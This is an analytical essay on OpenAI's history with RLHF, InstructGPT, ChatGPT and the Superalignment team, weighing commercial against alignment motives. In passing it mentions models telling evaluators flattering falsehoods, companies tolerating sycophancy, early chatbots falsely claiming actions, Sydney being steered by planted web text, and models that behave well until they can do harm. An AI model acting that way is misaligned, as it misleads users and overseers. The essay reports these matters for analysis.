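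In January, Lowe and Leike wrote that OpenAI cared about the alignment tax because people are less likely to adopt alignment techniques that make models worse at tasks they care about. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same argument to the future, when a high tax could tempt developers to leave very capable systems unaligned. Christiano had made nearly the same point in his slides of January 2017, so OpenAI didn't invent the argument to make a product improvement sound nobler.

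Any product team would also want to fix a sharp drop in translation quality, since some customers asked for translations and prospective customers may compare models on public tests. But mixing in the original training text made little difference to how much labellers liked the answers to customers' prompts, so a team that cared only about those preferences could have skipped it.

The fix also seems to have made the models less truthful. On TruthfulQA's standard question-and-answer format, automatic scoring rated 75% of the largest model's answers true and informative after PPO alone, and 69% with the original text mixed in. For the smallest model, the share fell from 52% to 29%. The real differences may have been smaller, because automatic scoring overrated the PPO models. The researchers still chose the mixed version as InstructGPT. This would make sense for a company that wanted a capable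 product, and also for alignment researchers who thought nobody would use their method unless it kept models capable.

### From customers to AGI

Ouyang and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to lessons for alignment research. They described their approach as improving current systems "instead of focusing abstractly on aligning AI systems that don't yet exist". They conceded that this didn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but said it showed them what worked and forced them to keep pace with the rest of machine learning.

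Besides the low cost of alignment, "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" drew three main lessons: alignment carried over to some tasks without direct supervision, the "alignment tax" (performance lost through alignment) was low, and alignment worked in a product with real customers. An executive could have read the same list as a business case. The researchers' interest in alignment shows mostly in the reasons they gave for each lesson, such as the worry that capable systems would be left unaligned.

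In the shorter version for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Ouyang and colleagues cut the passages on superhuman systems and on testing with customers. They also replaced the mention of OpenAI's API with "a language model API". Conferences limit length and often require anonymous submissions, which probably explains both changes. The researchers evidently thought the results didn't need the argument about superhuman AI, but the cuts don't suggest that the purpose had changed.

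In OpenAI's August post, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu made a fuller case for learning from customers. They wanted to apply alignment methods to the most capable systems available and find out where the methods failed. Paying customers supplied varied tasks and noticed problems that the researchers had missed. For example, some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original models, a problem that had not shown up in public tests.

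The example supports the claim that customers notice things researchers don't. But lost creativity would also interest a product manager, and it has little obvious bearing on whether people can control AGI. The post also raises the concern that a model doing work people can't judge might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. A flattering falsehood that fools a labeller may well satisfy a customer too, so customer satisfaction wouldn't prove that the method was working.

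Customers could still help OpenAI learn how much feedback a model needs, how well it handles new requests and whether anyone will accept the alignment tax. This helped alignment research, but mainly by making RLHF practical and much less by showing what should come after it.

OpenAI's 2022 post "Our approach to alignment research" described RLHF as a building block worth perfecting, even though OpenAI didn't expect it to be enough to align AGI. This is a reasonable argument for getting RLHF to work well, but a weaker one for continuing to refine it on tasks that people can easily judge. Commercial benefit is the simpler explanation for that work. The post also warned that if AI progress took a sudden turn, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful.

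The same post describes work that is harder to explain commercially. OpenAI had trained a model to criticise its own summaries, and its criticisms helped people find about 50% more flaws. They also helped when people had deliberately written summaries to be plausible but wrong. The team was also preparing coding tasks that unaided people would struggle to judge reliably. A better critic could eventually improve a product, but customers were hardly asking for tests with deliberately misleading summaries, which addressed a problem that the team expected from future AI.

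OpenAI admitted that it was underinvesting in robustness and in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. This could reflect a preference for research that helped the product, as could the decline of interpretability work after Chris Olah left. But OpenAI gave no reason for the underinvestment, and it asked researchers in both areas to apply for jobs.

### Persuading other developers

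Leike, Schulman and Wu wanted every AGI developer to use the best alignment techniques, and hoped that InstructGPT would inspire other companies to invest in alignment. OpenAI published its training method in considerable detail, including many of the numerical settings. A company that saw RLHF only as an advantage over its competitors would have had good reason to keep more of this secret. OpenAI did withhold some of it. When the conference asked whether they had included the code and data needed to reproduce their main results, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No". Publishing also helped OpenAI recruit, so its openness is only moderate evidence that it invested in RLHF as alignment research.

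OpenAI appealed to other developers on grounds of both safety and profit. In March 2022, it wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that basic safety research "offers significant benefits for the commercial utility of AI systems". This shows that OpenAI saw commercial value in safety work by then. It doesn't show that profit was the main reason for the work, because a company that sincerely wanted others to invest in safety would also have told them it was profitable.

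In June, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* recommended learning from human feedback to minimise unsafe behaviour. When OpenAI launched its API in 2020, it had offered customers the same technique to improve performance on their own tasks. The company may have adopted the safety language because it sounded better, but it had also learned since 2020 that InstructGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3 and, when asked to be respectful, produced less toxic text.

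By November, the labelling company Scale, which profited from human feedback, was also promoting RLHF. On a website Scale ran, *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) promised to explain how RLHF could give better results with less data and at lower cost. RLHF could evidently appeal to customers who weren't worried about AGI.

### What staff said about the company

People who led or did alignment research wrote the January and August posts, so the posts are better evidence of the researchers' purposes than of the executives'. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Jacob Hilton gave his opinion that the executives cared about reducing the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, though this was not the only factor in their decisions, and that OpenAI's alignment work was "much more than just a token effort". He also reported that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had recently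 begun spending half his time on safety.

Sutskever's time is better evidence than the praise, since half of a chief scientist's working week is a bigger commitment. But he committed that time after OpenAI had started selling InstructGPT, and Hilton didn't connect it with RLHF. It suggests that at least one leader took future risks seriously in 2022, but not that OpenAI had funded InstructGPT for that reason.

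Hilton's opinions about OpenAI's leadership carry less weight because members of the leadership reviewed his draft and he later disowned many of his views. But he also wrote that only a minority of employees would give existential risk as their top reason for joining, and that the company should put more into alignment. If he had to choose, he guessed he would rather OpenAI slow down its work on more capable AI than speed it up. These remarks make it less likely that he was simply promoting his employer, and they suggest that the alignment researchers' motives were not typical of the company.

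Some readers disagreed sharply with *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. One accused OpenAI of passing off efforts to stop models offending people as important alignment work, but made an exception for the August post. Another warned that some people who knew the company well had signed non-disparagement agreements, so a lack of criticism from insiders might mean little.

A commenter who had worked at OpenAI instead thought the company was driven in significant part by a desire to do something impactful and to enjoy the short-term benefits of AI. InstructGPT made GPT-3 useful to many more people, so it would have appealed to people with that desire even if they expected little revenue from it and had no particular fear of AGI.

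## ChatGPT and after, 2022 to 2026: would OpenAI have built RLHF anyway, and what did it fund next?

John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, invented PPO and led the team that built ChatGPT, but other people ran the first human-feedback experiments. In a 2023 interview with Manke for the University of California, Berkeley, he said that OpenAI's safety team had worked on RLHF to align models with human preferences. He joined the work around the time GPT-3 finished training because he saw potential in the research.

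In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Schulman gave a more practical reason to Chauhan, who hosts a podcast about reinforcement learning. GPT-3 had amazed him, and he decided that the next frontier was making language models "actually useful". He was also interested in the research question of how to judge an AI system's work on real-world tasks. A program can keep score in a video game, but people have to decide whether a system did well in the real world, which gets harder as the tasks get harder.

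When Chauhan asked about alignment, Schulman described it mostly as getting a model to try to do the right thing. He saw RLHF as a practical step towards computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that AI systems should stay uncertain about what people value and keep trying to find out. Schulman evidently cared about both usefulness and alignment, but he put usefulness first when he explained why he had taken up RLHF.

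### From a web browser to a chatbot

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a 2021 project in which Schulman and his colleagues connected a language model to a web browser. The model could search, click on links and quote from pages before writing an answer with citations. They built it partly because GPT-3 often got its facts wrong, and partly to find out whether a language model could carry out a task with many steps.

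The team took its questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of science, history and current events. The raters often knew nothing about the subject, so they relied on the citations to judge the answers, and comparing two answers could take half an hour. This is close to the problem Amodei and Christiano had called scalable oversight. A company building a better search tool would also have had to solve it.

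The move to chat had more to do with users. Schulman told Patel that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, and that the model sometimes needs to check what they meant. So his team started building a conversational assistant with GPT-3.5, which had finished training at the beginning of 2022. They were soon excited by how well it helped with code.

Chat also made the labellers' job easier. InstructGPT's labellers had to decide what it meant to continue a piece of text helpfully, which confused them and the model. For chat, most people already had some idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Early versions of the chatbot would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, and OpenAI corrected this with only about 30 examples of the model explaining what it couldn't do.

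*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) gave a slightly different origin, in which OpenAI first thought of chat as a way to improve its models, because people's replies would provide constant feedback on whether the model had done a good job. That could serve research or product development, and Kahn didn't connect it with concern about future AI.

Heaven (2023) interviewed Schulman, Jan Leike and two of their colleagues for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. Leike, the head of alignment, said OpenAI had asked its raters to reward the chatbot for being helpful, truthful and non-toxic. It should ask a question when a request was unclear, admit that it was an AI system and refuse requests for things it wasn't supposed to do. Clarifying questions mainly help users, refusals mainly prevent harm, and truthfulness does both.

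In Heaven's interview, Leike said the team had made an existing system "more aligned with what humans want to do with it". None of the four interviewees described the chatbot as an experiment in controlling systems more capable than people.

### A launch with low expectations

OpenAI's safety checks for ChatGPT were fairly modest. Staff and outside groups tried to make it misbehave, and trusted users had early access. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the team hadn't considered it a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already available. Schulman said that ChatGPT had been somewhat more factual and safer than other models in limited tests, so they went ahead. According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety functions, missed it.

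OpenAI's commercial hopes seem to have been modest too. Schulman told Manke that nobody at the company was very excited about ChatGPT, because the much stronger GPT-4 had already finished training. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives who had tried the chatbot liked it, but none raved about it. Kahn reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said testers hadn't known what to talk to it about. The company had then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data and went back to the general one almost as a last resort.

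In a staff betting pool, the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users. ChatGPT had a million within five days. Kahn noted that OpenAI was raising money from investors at the time, which could explain the timing of the launch, but OpenAI said it was a coincidence.

According to documents Kahn saw, OpenAI's projected revenue for 2022 was just under $30 million, and its projected loss was more than $500 million. InstructGPT was the default model for its customers for most of that year. OpenAI forecast that, with ChatGPT attracting customers, revenue would reach $200 million in 2023 and more than $1 billion in 2024. RLHF had therefore brought in little money before ChatGPT, though executives could have funded it in the hope that it would bring in more.

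### Christiano and Habryka disagree about what RLHF was worth

In January 2023 Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He said that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder methods. He expected RLHF to matter more as AI improved, but said other people would certainly have built it by then.

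Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Christiano posted the essay, said he was very confused by this. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models.

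Habryka also doubted that other companies had been about to build RLHF. A long time had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he said that no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF training, except Anthropic. He didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

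Christiano replied that other changes mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary people and had made it easy for them to try. Most of them did not know how good GPT-3 was, let alone its successors. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He also thought people would eventually have found out what language models could do, probably when GPT-4 came out.

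Leike and Schulman, who helped make ChatGPT, partly supported him. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, and Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as those models on standard tests but was easier to use. But OpenAI had also trained the earlier models on human feedback, so comparing them with ChatGPT measures the value of chat more than the value of RLHF.

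Habryka thought good training conversations would have been much harder to produce than Christiano supposed. RLHF let OpenAI adjust a model's behaviour more finely, for example to stop it saying controversial things, which Habryka considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem was that the underlying models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about Schulman. Christiano thought Schulman wanted to make useful things and would have built ChatGPT, or something just as good, without the earlier safety work. Habryka thought Schulman cared enough about safety that a forceful argument about RLHF's commercial effects would have dissuaded him. Schulman's interview with Chauhan supports Christiano's view, since Schulman had taken up RLHF to make models useful. He also told Manke that an AI takeover was "quite unlikely",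 although he wanted to be very careful about it.

The $10 billion turned out to be less of a disagreement than it first seemed. Habryka was counting AI spending by large technology companies as well as start-ups, which he guessed would come to $200–500 billion in 2023. He thought this could vary by about half from year to year, and that new products caused about half of the variation:

$200–500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50–125 billion

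ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that to be worth $10 billion, which Habryka found plausible for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano had taken him to mean investment in OpenAI. Once he understood the definition, he said he was probably happy to agree. These were their positions by the end:

| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much did ChatGPT add to AI investment? | 2–5%, on Habryka's broad definition | About $10 billion, which he later raised by half |
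| How much sooner would AGI arrive because of it? | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much of its effect was due to RLHF? | Little, since supervised training would have done about as well | At least half |

In a footnote he added much later, Christiano also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. All of these numbers are guesses, and the first two rows are about ChatGPT as a whole. Only the last row concerns whether OpenAI needed RLHF for its business, a question the two men never settled.

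### Sydney

In February 2023, people began sharing bizarre and hostile conversations with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney. Habryka thought this might settle the argument. He believed Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next-best method after RLHF, imitation of chat transcripts, and he called the result "economically unviable". If he was right, a large company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. He predicted Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

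The evidence is weak because Habryka was relying on guesses by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Branwen also thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Someone in the discussion pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor training data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical and offered to bet on it.

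Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing ran on one of its next-generation models, which Microsoft had customised for search. Sydney could also search the web, which ChatGPT couldn't do at the time, so users could influence it by planting text on web pages. Because of these differences, nobody could tell how much of Sydney's behaviour was due to the lack of RLHF, if Microsoft had left it out at all.

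The episode did suggest a more careful version of Habryka's argument. One participant guessed that supervised training and RLHF differ only modestly in how many good answers they produce, but more in how well they prevent terrible ones. Ordinary tests mostly measure typical answers, but a company worried about its reputation cares a lot about the worst answers, so it might pay for RLHF even if the average answer barely improved.

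Schulman gave better evidence in 2024, when Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. He thought one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough. But he thought people "could have gotten pretty close", with some difficulty, by editing the model's own answers and retraining it over several rounds.

On this account, Christiano was mostly right that OpenAI could have managed without reinforcement learning, and Habryka was right that simple imitation was a poor substitute. A company that wanted ChatGPT would have needed to pay people to judge and correct a model's outputs repeatedly, but it probably wouldn't have needed a reward model or PPO.

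### Would other companies have built it?

If commercial motives alone were enough to produce RLHF, other companies should have developed it independently by the end of 2022, but they mostly had not. Google had plenty of money and good researchers, but it hadn't made RLHF central to its chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, and it trained the early 2022 version of LaMDA without it.

Google's DeepMind had recently trained a chatbot called Sparrow on human feedback, with separate reward models for separate rules. Schulman mentioned it to Chauhan as a promising way to simplify the raters' long instructions. But DeepMind had helped invent RLHF, and Geoffrey Irving had moved there from OpenAI, so Sparrow, like Anthropic's models, isn't an independent discovery of RLHF.

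Habryka therefore seems right about who had the method in 2022, but others might still have developed it later. Once Christiano and his colleagues had published their results, a rival could wait and copy them, and before ChatGPT rivals had little reason to hurry. Google and Meta both adopted RLHF. Christiano said his team had worked on it "before it was a big deal commercially", and that others would have done it when it mattered.

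This bears on the company's reasons more than on the researchers'. If OpenAI would have paid for RLHF by 2022 purely to improve its products, then its spending that year is poor evidence that executives cared about alignment, though they may have had both motives.

The same reasoning doesn't work for Christiano, because a person can have good reasons to speed up something that others would have done later for money. He said he had never believed that RLHF wouldn't happen, but he wanted it to happen sooner so that researchers could start on whatever came next. He also wanted to steer developers towards a clean method with a goal they could change, rather than a collection of quick fixes.

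Commercial motives explain little of OpenAI's work on RLHF in 2017, before it had customers, and only part of it in 2020, when simpler training could have made GPT-3 easier to use. OpenAI probably had the method years before it needed it because of its safety researchers. By early 2023, more than a million people were using a chatbot trained with RLHF, and OpenAI would certainly have kept paying for it for commercial reasons alone.

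### Altman calls the division "fuzzier than people think"

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, dated February 24, 2023, Sam Altman wrote that safety and capabilities were correlated in many ways and that it was "a false dichotomy to talk about them separately". He said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He gave the shift from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of progress towards aligned models.

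Altman was blunter a month later in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, recorded on March 20, six days after GPT-4's release. He said that OpenAI had not yet found a way to align a very powerful system, but that RLHF worked at the current scale. He added that "maybe it's not even mostly an alignment capability", because RLHF made a system better and easier to use. He thought people outside the field didn't appreciate how close alignment and capability work were, and called the division between them "much fuzzier than people think".

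This is the most direct evidence of how OpenAI's chief executive saw RLHF. Altman had an interest in calling it alignment, as his company had done for years, but he volunteered that the label might be mostly wrong. He said this in 2023, though, after ChatGPT had succeeded, and he may have seen RLHF differently when OpenAI approved the earlier work. His remarks also implied that releasing more capable models quickly would help with safety, which suited a company that wanted to release them.

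In the February post, Altman also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. To know whether it had, OpenAI would need to tell the two apart. That may be possible, since he said only that they were correlated, and he told Fridman that they differed in some important cases. Spending on those cases is useful for judging OpenAI's motives, because commercial interest can't explain it as easily.

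### The next steps after RLHF

Christiano wrote in his January 2023 essay that improving RLHF was not automatically alignment work, and that researchers should explain how a project addresses an important failure. As next steps, he was particularly keen on training AI systems to give correct answers where people can't easily judge the results. He also wanted researchers to create small examples of the dangerous behaviour they feared, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm.

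If OpenAI's leaders saw RLHF as a first step in alignment, we would expect them to have funded work like this, and they did fund some of it before ChatGPT. In 2021 the alignment team trained models to summarise books in stages, and in 2022 it trained models to criticise their own summaries. Schulman told Chauhan in 2022 that he too was working on AI-written critiques to help people evaluate answers.

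Progress may have been slow for reasons unrelated to funding. Christiano said he had expected debate, and methods that break a task into parts, to begin working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was wrong, and the models needed to be roughly a hundred times larger. For much of the time OpenAI was perfecting RLHF, it might have gained little by spending heavily on these methods.

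Christiano thought this was also the best argument against his own work. If the follow-up research only started to work with later models, the safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else until then. This argument weakens his claim that RLHF was worth doing early, but it doesn't make his motive less sincere, because he had expected the follow-up to work sooner.

By 2023 OpenAI had much stronger models and much more money. In his February post, Altman, the chief executive, said the company planned to use AI to help people evaluate complex models in the short term, and to come up with new ideas for alignment in the longer term. Leike, Schulman and Jeffrey Wu had proposed essentially the same plan in August 2022.

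### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity, a problem OpenAI said it could not yet solve. The plan relied heavily on getting AI to do alignment research. Leike told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that recent developments had favoured alignment, because large language models understand ordinary language and know a lot about people.

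OpenAI promised Superalignment "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was very different from its commitment to RLHF, which had needed little computing power and had improved a product. Superalignment would use computing power that OpenAI could otherwise use for ChatGPT or new models, and it might produce nothing to sell.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. Six people familiar with the team told him that it got far less than 20%, and that its computing was budgeted in the same quarterly reviews as everyone else's. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra computing between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

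One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. If the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units, the promise could have meant 20 units over four years. OpenAI could then have given the team five units a year, or one or two a year and the rest in the fourth year. The promise could also have meant 20% in each of the four years.

*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), puts the team's actual share of compute at 1% to 2%, often on the company's oldest hardware. That would be well below an even yearly share. It might just fit a plan to provide nearly all of the compute in the last year, but OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year.

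In a 2024 letter, OpenAI wrote that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company over several years, not for one team, and that it was upholding the commitment. But it had made the promise when it announced the team, as part of the same effort. Under the broader definition, OpenAI might count training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway.

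Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some of them feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Five said the shortage had grown worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's support, fired Altman and then had to take him back, but another said it had been there from the start. If the shortage did grow worse after Sutskever lost his influence, the team's funding had depended more on one powerful supporter than on a settled policy.

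The whole company may also have been short of computing power, since demand for ChatGPT was enormous. Kahn didn't report how often other research teams had their requests refused. But a public promise of a fifth of the company's computing power should have protected the team from an ordinary shortage. When alignment research competed with products and more capable models, OpenAI's leaders seem to have given it much less than they had promised.

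The team still did real research, and it had about 25 people by the time it closed. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI paid for this work even though it had no obvious use in a product. Kahn's source said the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

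### The departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike both announced their departures in May 2024. Leike wrote that OpenAI's safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that over several months his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and its research had become harder and harder to do. OpenAI told the remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

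Leike is an important witness because he had seen OpenAI fund alignment research both with and without commercial value. He had co-written the 2017 paper, run the alignment team that produced InstructGPT and helped to make ChatGPT. He also took a risk by speaking, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, people who criticised the company could lose their shares. Altman apologised for this and said that OpenAI had never enforced it.

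His complaint doesn't show that OpenAI had only ever wanted products. In Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, he is quoted as saying that safety culture had declined over "the past years", which could include the period when OpenAI developed InstructGPT. But he said the shortage of computing power came in his last few months there. In August 2022, while hiring for the alignment team, he wrote enthusiastically about its work.

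Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said his reason was not a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, and that the company's leaders were committed to investing in it.

The two men may have been describing different parts of the company. Schulman led the group that turned base models into products, and its work had always included alignment work that customers notice. Leike's team was working on systems that didn't exist yet. Schulman's praise deserves some weight because he knew the leaders well, but a departing co-founder has reasons to be polite, and he left to do more alignment research at a competitor.

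Fortune (2024) listed seven other safety researchers who had left by late August, including Jeffrey Wu. Wu, Leike and Schulman had written the August 2022 plan, in which RLHF was the first stage and AI-assisted oversight the next. Two years later, none of them worked at OpenAI. People leave companies for many reasons, and OpenAI could continue the plan without them, but other people now decided what RLHF would lead to.

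### Learning from products

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman thanked him and said OpenAI's approach to safety should include rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". As Kahn pointed out, this put much more emphasis on testing models OpenAI was already developing than on working out in theory how to make later ones safe.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes this a general principle. It says the company treats safety as a science and learns from releasing models step by step "rather than just theoretical principles". It also says OpenAI must test its systems in the real world because nobody can predict every future alignment problem from theory. Leike had made a similar case for learning from customers in 2022, but he also wanted research on problems that customers would never report.

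Centring safety work on released products is convenient for a company that sells them, though it could also be the best way to find many dangers. It makes OpenAI's motives harder to judge from its spending, because most safety money then goes to systems that also earn revenue. Safety and commercial motives should lead to different spending mainly on failures that users don't mind.

Flattery is one of these, and OpenAI's alignment researchers warned about it in 2022. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the major AI companies had documented the problem and sometimes tolerated it. A company concerned only with sales would have little reason to correct an overly agreeable model until customers complained.

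## How the word "alignment" shaped outside views of RLHF

Jeremy Kahn sent a special edition of his Fortune newsletter on January 27, 2022, the day OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model. He wrote that OpenAI had made significant progress on "The Alignment Problem" and linked the company's interest in the problem to its plan to build AGI. His examples were more ordinary, such as GPT-3 failing to explain the moon landing and producing racist and sexist text.

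The announcement itself made a narrower claim, that OpenAI's GPT-3 models "aren't aligned with their users", and didn't mention AGI. The broader meaning probably came from Kahn's interview with Ilya Sutskever, who called alignment critical to the company's mission. Kahn doubted that AGI was close, but thought it was good that companies like OpenAI were "at least thinking hard about The Alignment Problem". He also saw the business appeal, writing that once a model is good enough, most companies care about whether it is safe and trustworthy. A reader new to the subject could still have concluded that a better writing assistant was a step towards controlling superhuman AI.

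VentureBeat covered the same launch mainly as a story about toxic text. It pointed out that OpenAI hadn't studied how labellers' biases might affect the model, and that annotators tend to mark phrases in African-American English as toxic. OpenAI spoke openly about the commercial benefit of alignment. Sutskever told VentureBeat that more aligned models were doing better "from a simple market perspective", and that further work on alignment would keep making neural networks more capable. Jan Leike said that about half of the API's traffic had already been going through InstructGPT.

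People who knew the field saw that benefit too. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open research group EleutherAI, told VentureBeat that InstructGPT was one of the first consumer-facing uses of RLHF and that the method would probably become standard for many tasks. A researcher's blog post from around that time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, mentions "the obvious alignment angle" and then recommends the work to people who care only about capability, because a much smaller model had performed as well as GPT-3. The researcher also wanted someone to find out how much of the gain came from the algorithm and how much from the human data. OpenAI's customers could not answer that question, as events later that year showed.

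### Blaming RLHF for the wrong model

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 8, 2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, then OpenAI's main instruction-following model. "Mode collapse" here means that a model keeps giving nearly the same output when many others would be reasonable. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer. Even when janus changed the reply partway through, the model often returned to almost the same ending, that everyone must decide for themselves.

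When asked for a random whole number up to 100, the base model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight bias toward 42, while the newer model was strongly biased toward 97. Turning up the setting that controls randomness barely reduced that bias until the text became nonsense.

The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF", but OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which uses no reinforcement learning. RLHF was a plausible explanation because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores best, which one would expect to narrow a model's choices.

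After learning from what janus called multiple credible sources that the model hadn't been trained with RLHF, janus removed the reference to RLHF from the title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* and added a correction at the top. janus recalled that dozens of people had heard about the behaviour and none had pointed out the mistake. The acknowledgements thank people at OpenAI and Anthropic for useful discussions. It isn't clear that any of them knew how OpenAI had trained the model, but janus suspected that their silence had looked like confirmation. In the correction, janus apologised for helping to spread a "misinformation cascade".

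*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* points out that a clue had been public since January, in OpenAI's footnote about a slightly different training method. Few people seem to have noticed it. Kahn and VentureBeat had both described training with a reward model and then reported that OpenAI was making the resulting models its default.

Six days after janus's post, Austin Wang and Howard Chen taught a Princeton class on the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. Their slides identified text-davinci-001 as the model in the paper, which was also wrong, but said they didn't know what data or changes in procedure had produced text-davinci-002.

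RLHF can produce similar behaviour. Paul Christiano told janus about a model at OpenAI that researchers had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text, until every story ended at a wedding party. But *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* later found worse mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model. Some RLHF models gave more varied outputs than base models.

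This episode is good evidence of how little outsiders knew. Specialists who had spent months with a model couldn't tell from its behaviour whether OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, so they relied on OpenAI's names and descriptions. They knew that OpenAI called the model InstructGPT and that the InstructGPT paper was about RLHF, so they concluded that the model had been trained with RLHF. The episode is weaker evidence about the effect of the word "alignment", because the mistake was about which method OpenAI had used, and it led people to blame RLHF rather than overestimate its safety.

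In February 2025, forum users were still arguing about who was at fault. The post *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) called the episode a fairly definitive case of lying. It challenged readers to name anyone who had understood the situation between the January announcement and October 2022, when, according to the post, OpenAI published its index of models. Someone replied that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied, but had made the mistake easy and done little as an organisation to correct it, although individual researchers had. The reply seems closer to the truth, since OpenAI did disclose the difference, but in a place where almost nobody saw it.

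### How "alignment" became the name of a training stage

The term "alignment" came from outside OpenAI. In a comment on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, Christiano recalled first seeing it in Stuart Russell's phrase "value alignment". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, then used "aligned" for a system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Christiano wrote about "AI control" until 2017, when MIRI and Rob Bensinger persuaded him to change terms.

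Christiano was responding to a complaint that "alignment" had meant preventing human extinction until AI companies weakened its meaning. He said the word had never meant only that, and that the people who cared about AI risk had themselves defined it poorly. His critic accepted much of this history but still thought that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions was capabilities work.

Christiano thought that whether training counted as alignment depended on what the model already knew. Teaching a model what an instruction means makes it more capable, while getting it to follow an instruction it already understands is alignment. By this test, InstructGPT was mostly alignment work if OpenAI was right that the training unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had, a claim outsiders would have found hard to check.

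Anthropic researchers were applying the word "alignment" to chat assistants before OpenAI announced InstructGPT. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and her colleagues asked whether a well-written prompt was a workable starting point for alignment, and when learning from preferences beats imitation. They also warned that the failures of far more powerful systems might be devastating. Much as OpenAI later would, they used "alignment" for both an assistant's everyday behaviour and the distant danger from those systems.

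The Princeton class shows how broad this usage had become by November 2022. In the first part of the lecture, headed "Motivation: Alignment", Wang and Chen used Askell's criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and defined misalignment as a training objective that fails to capture what people want from a model. Under "Addressing Misalignment", they listed FLAN and T0, the two collections of academic tasks, and Google's chatbot LaMDA. The titles of those three papers refer to zero-shot learning, multitask training and dialogue, not alignment. For LaMDA, the solution to misalignment was to add a lot of conversation to the original training text. The instructors did not accept the term uncritically, though, since they also asked whether the model was aligned to the labellers or to the researchers.

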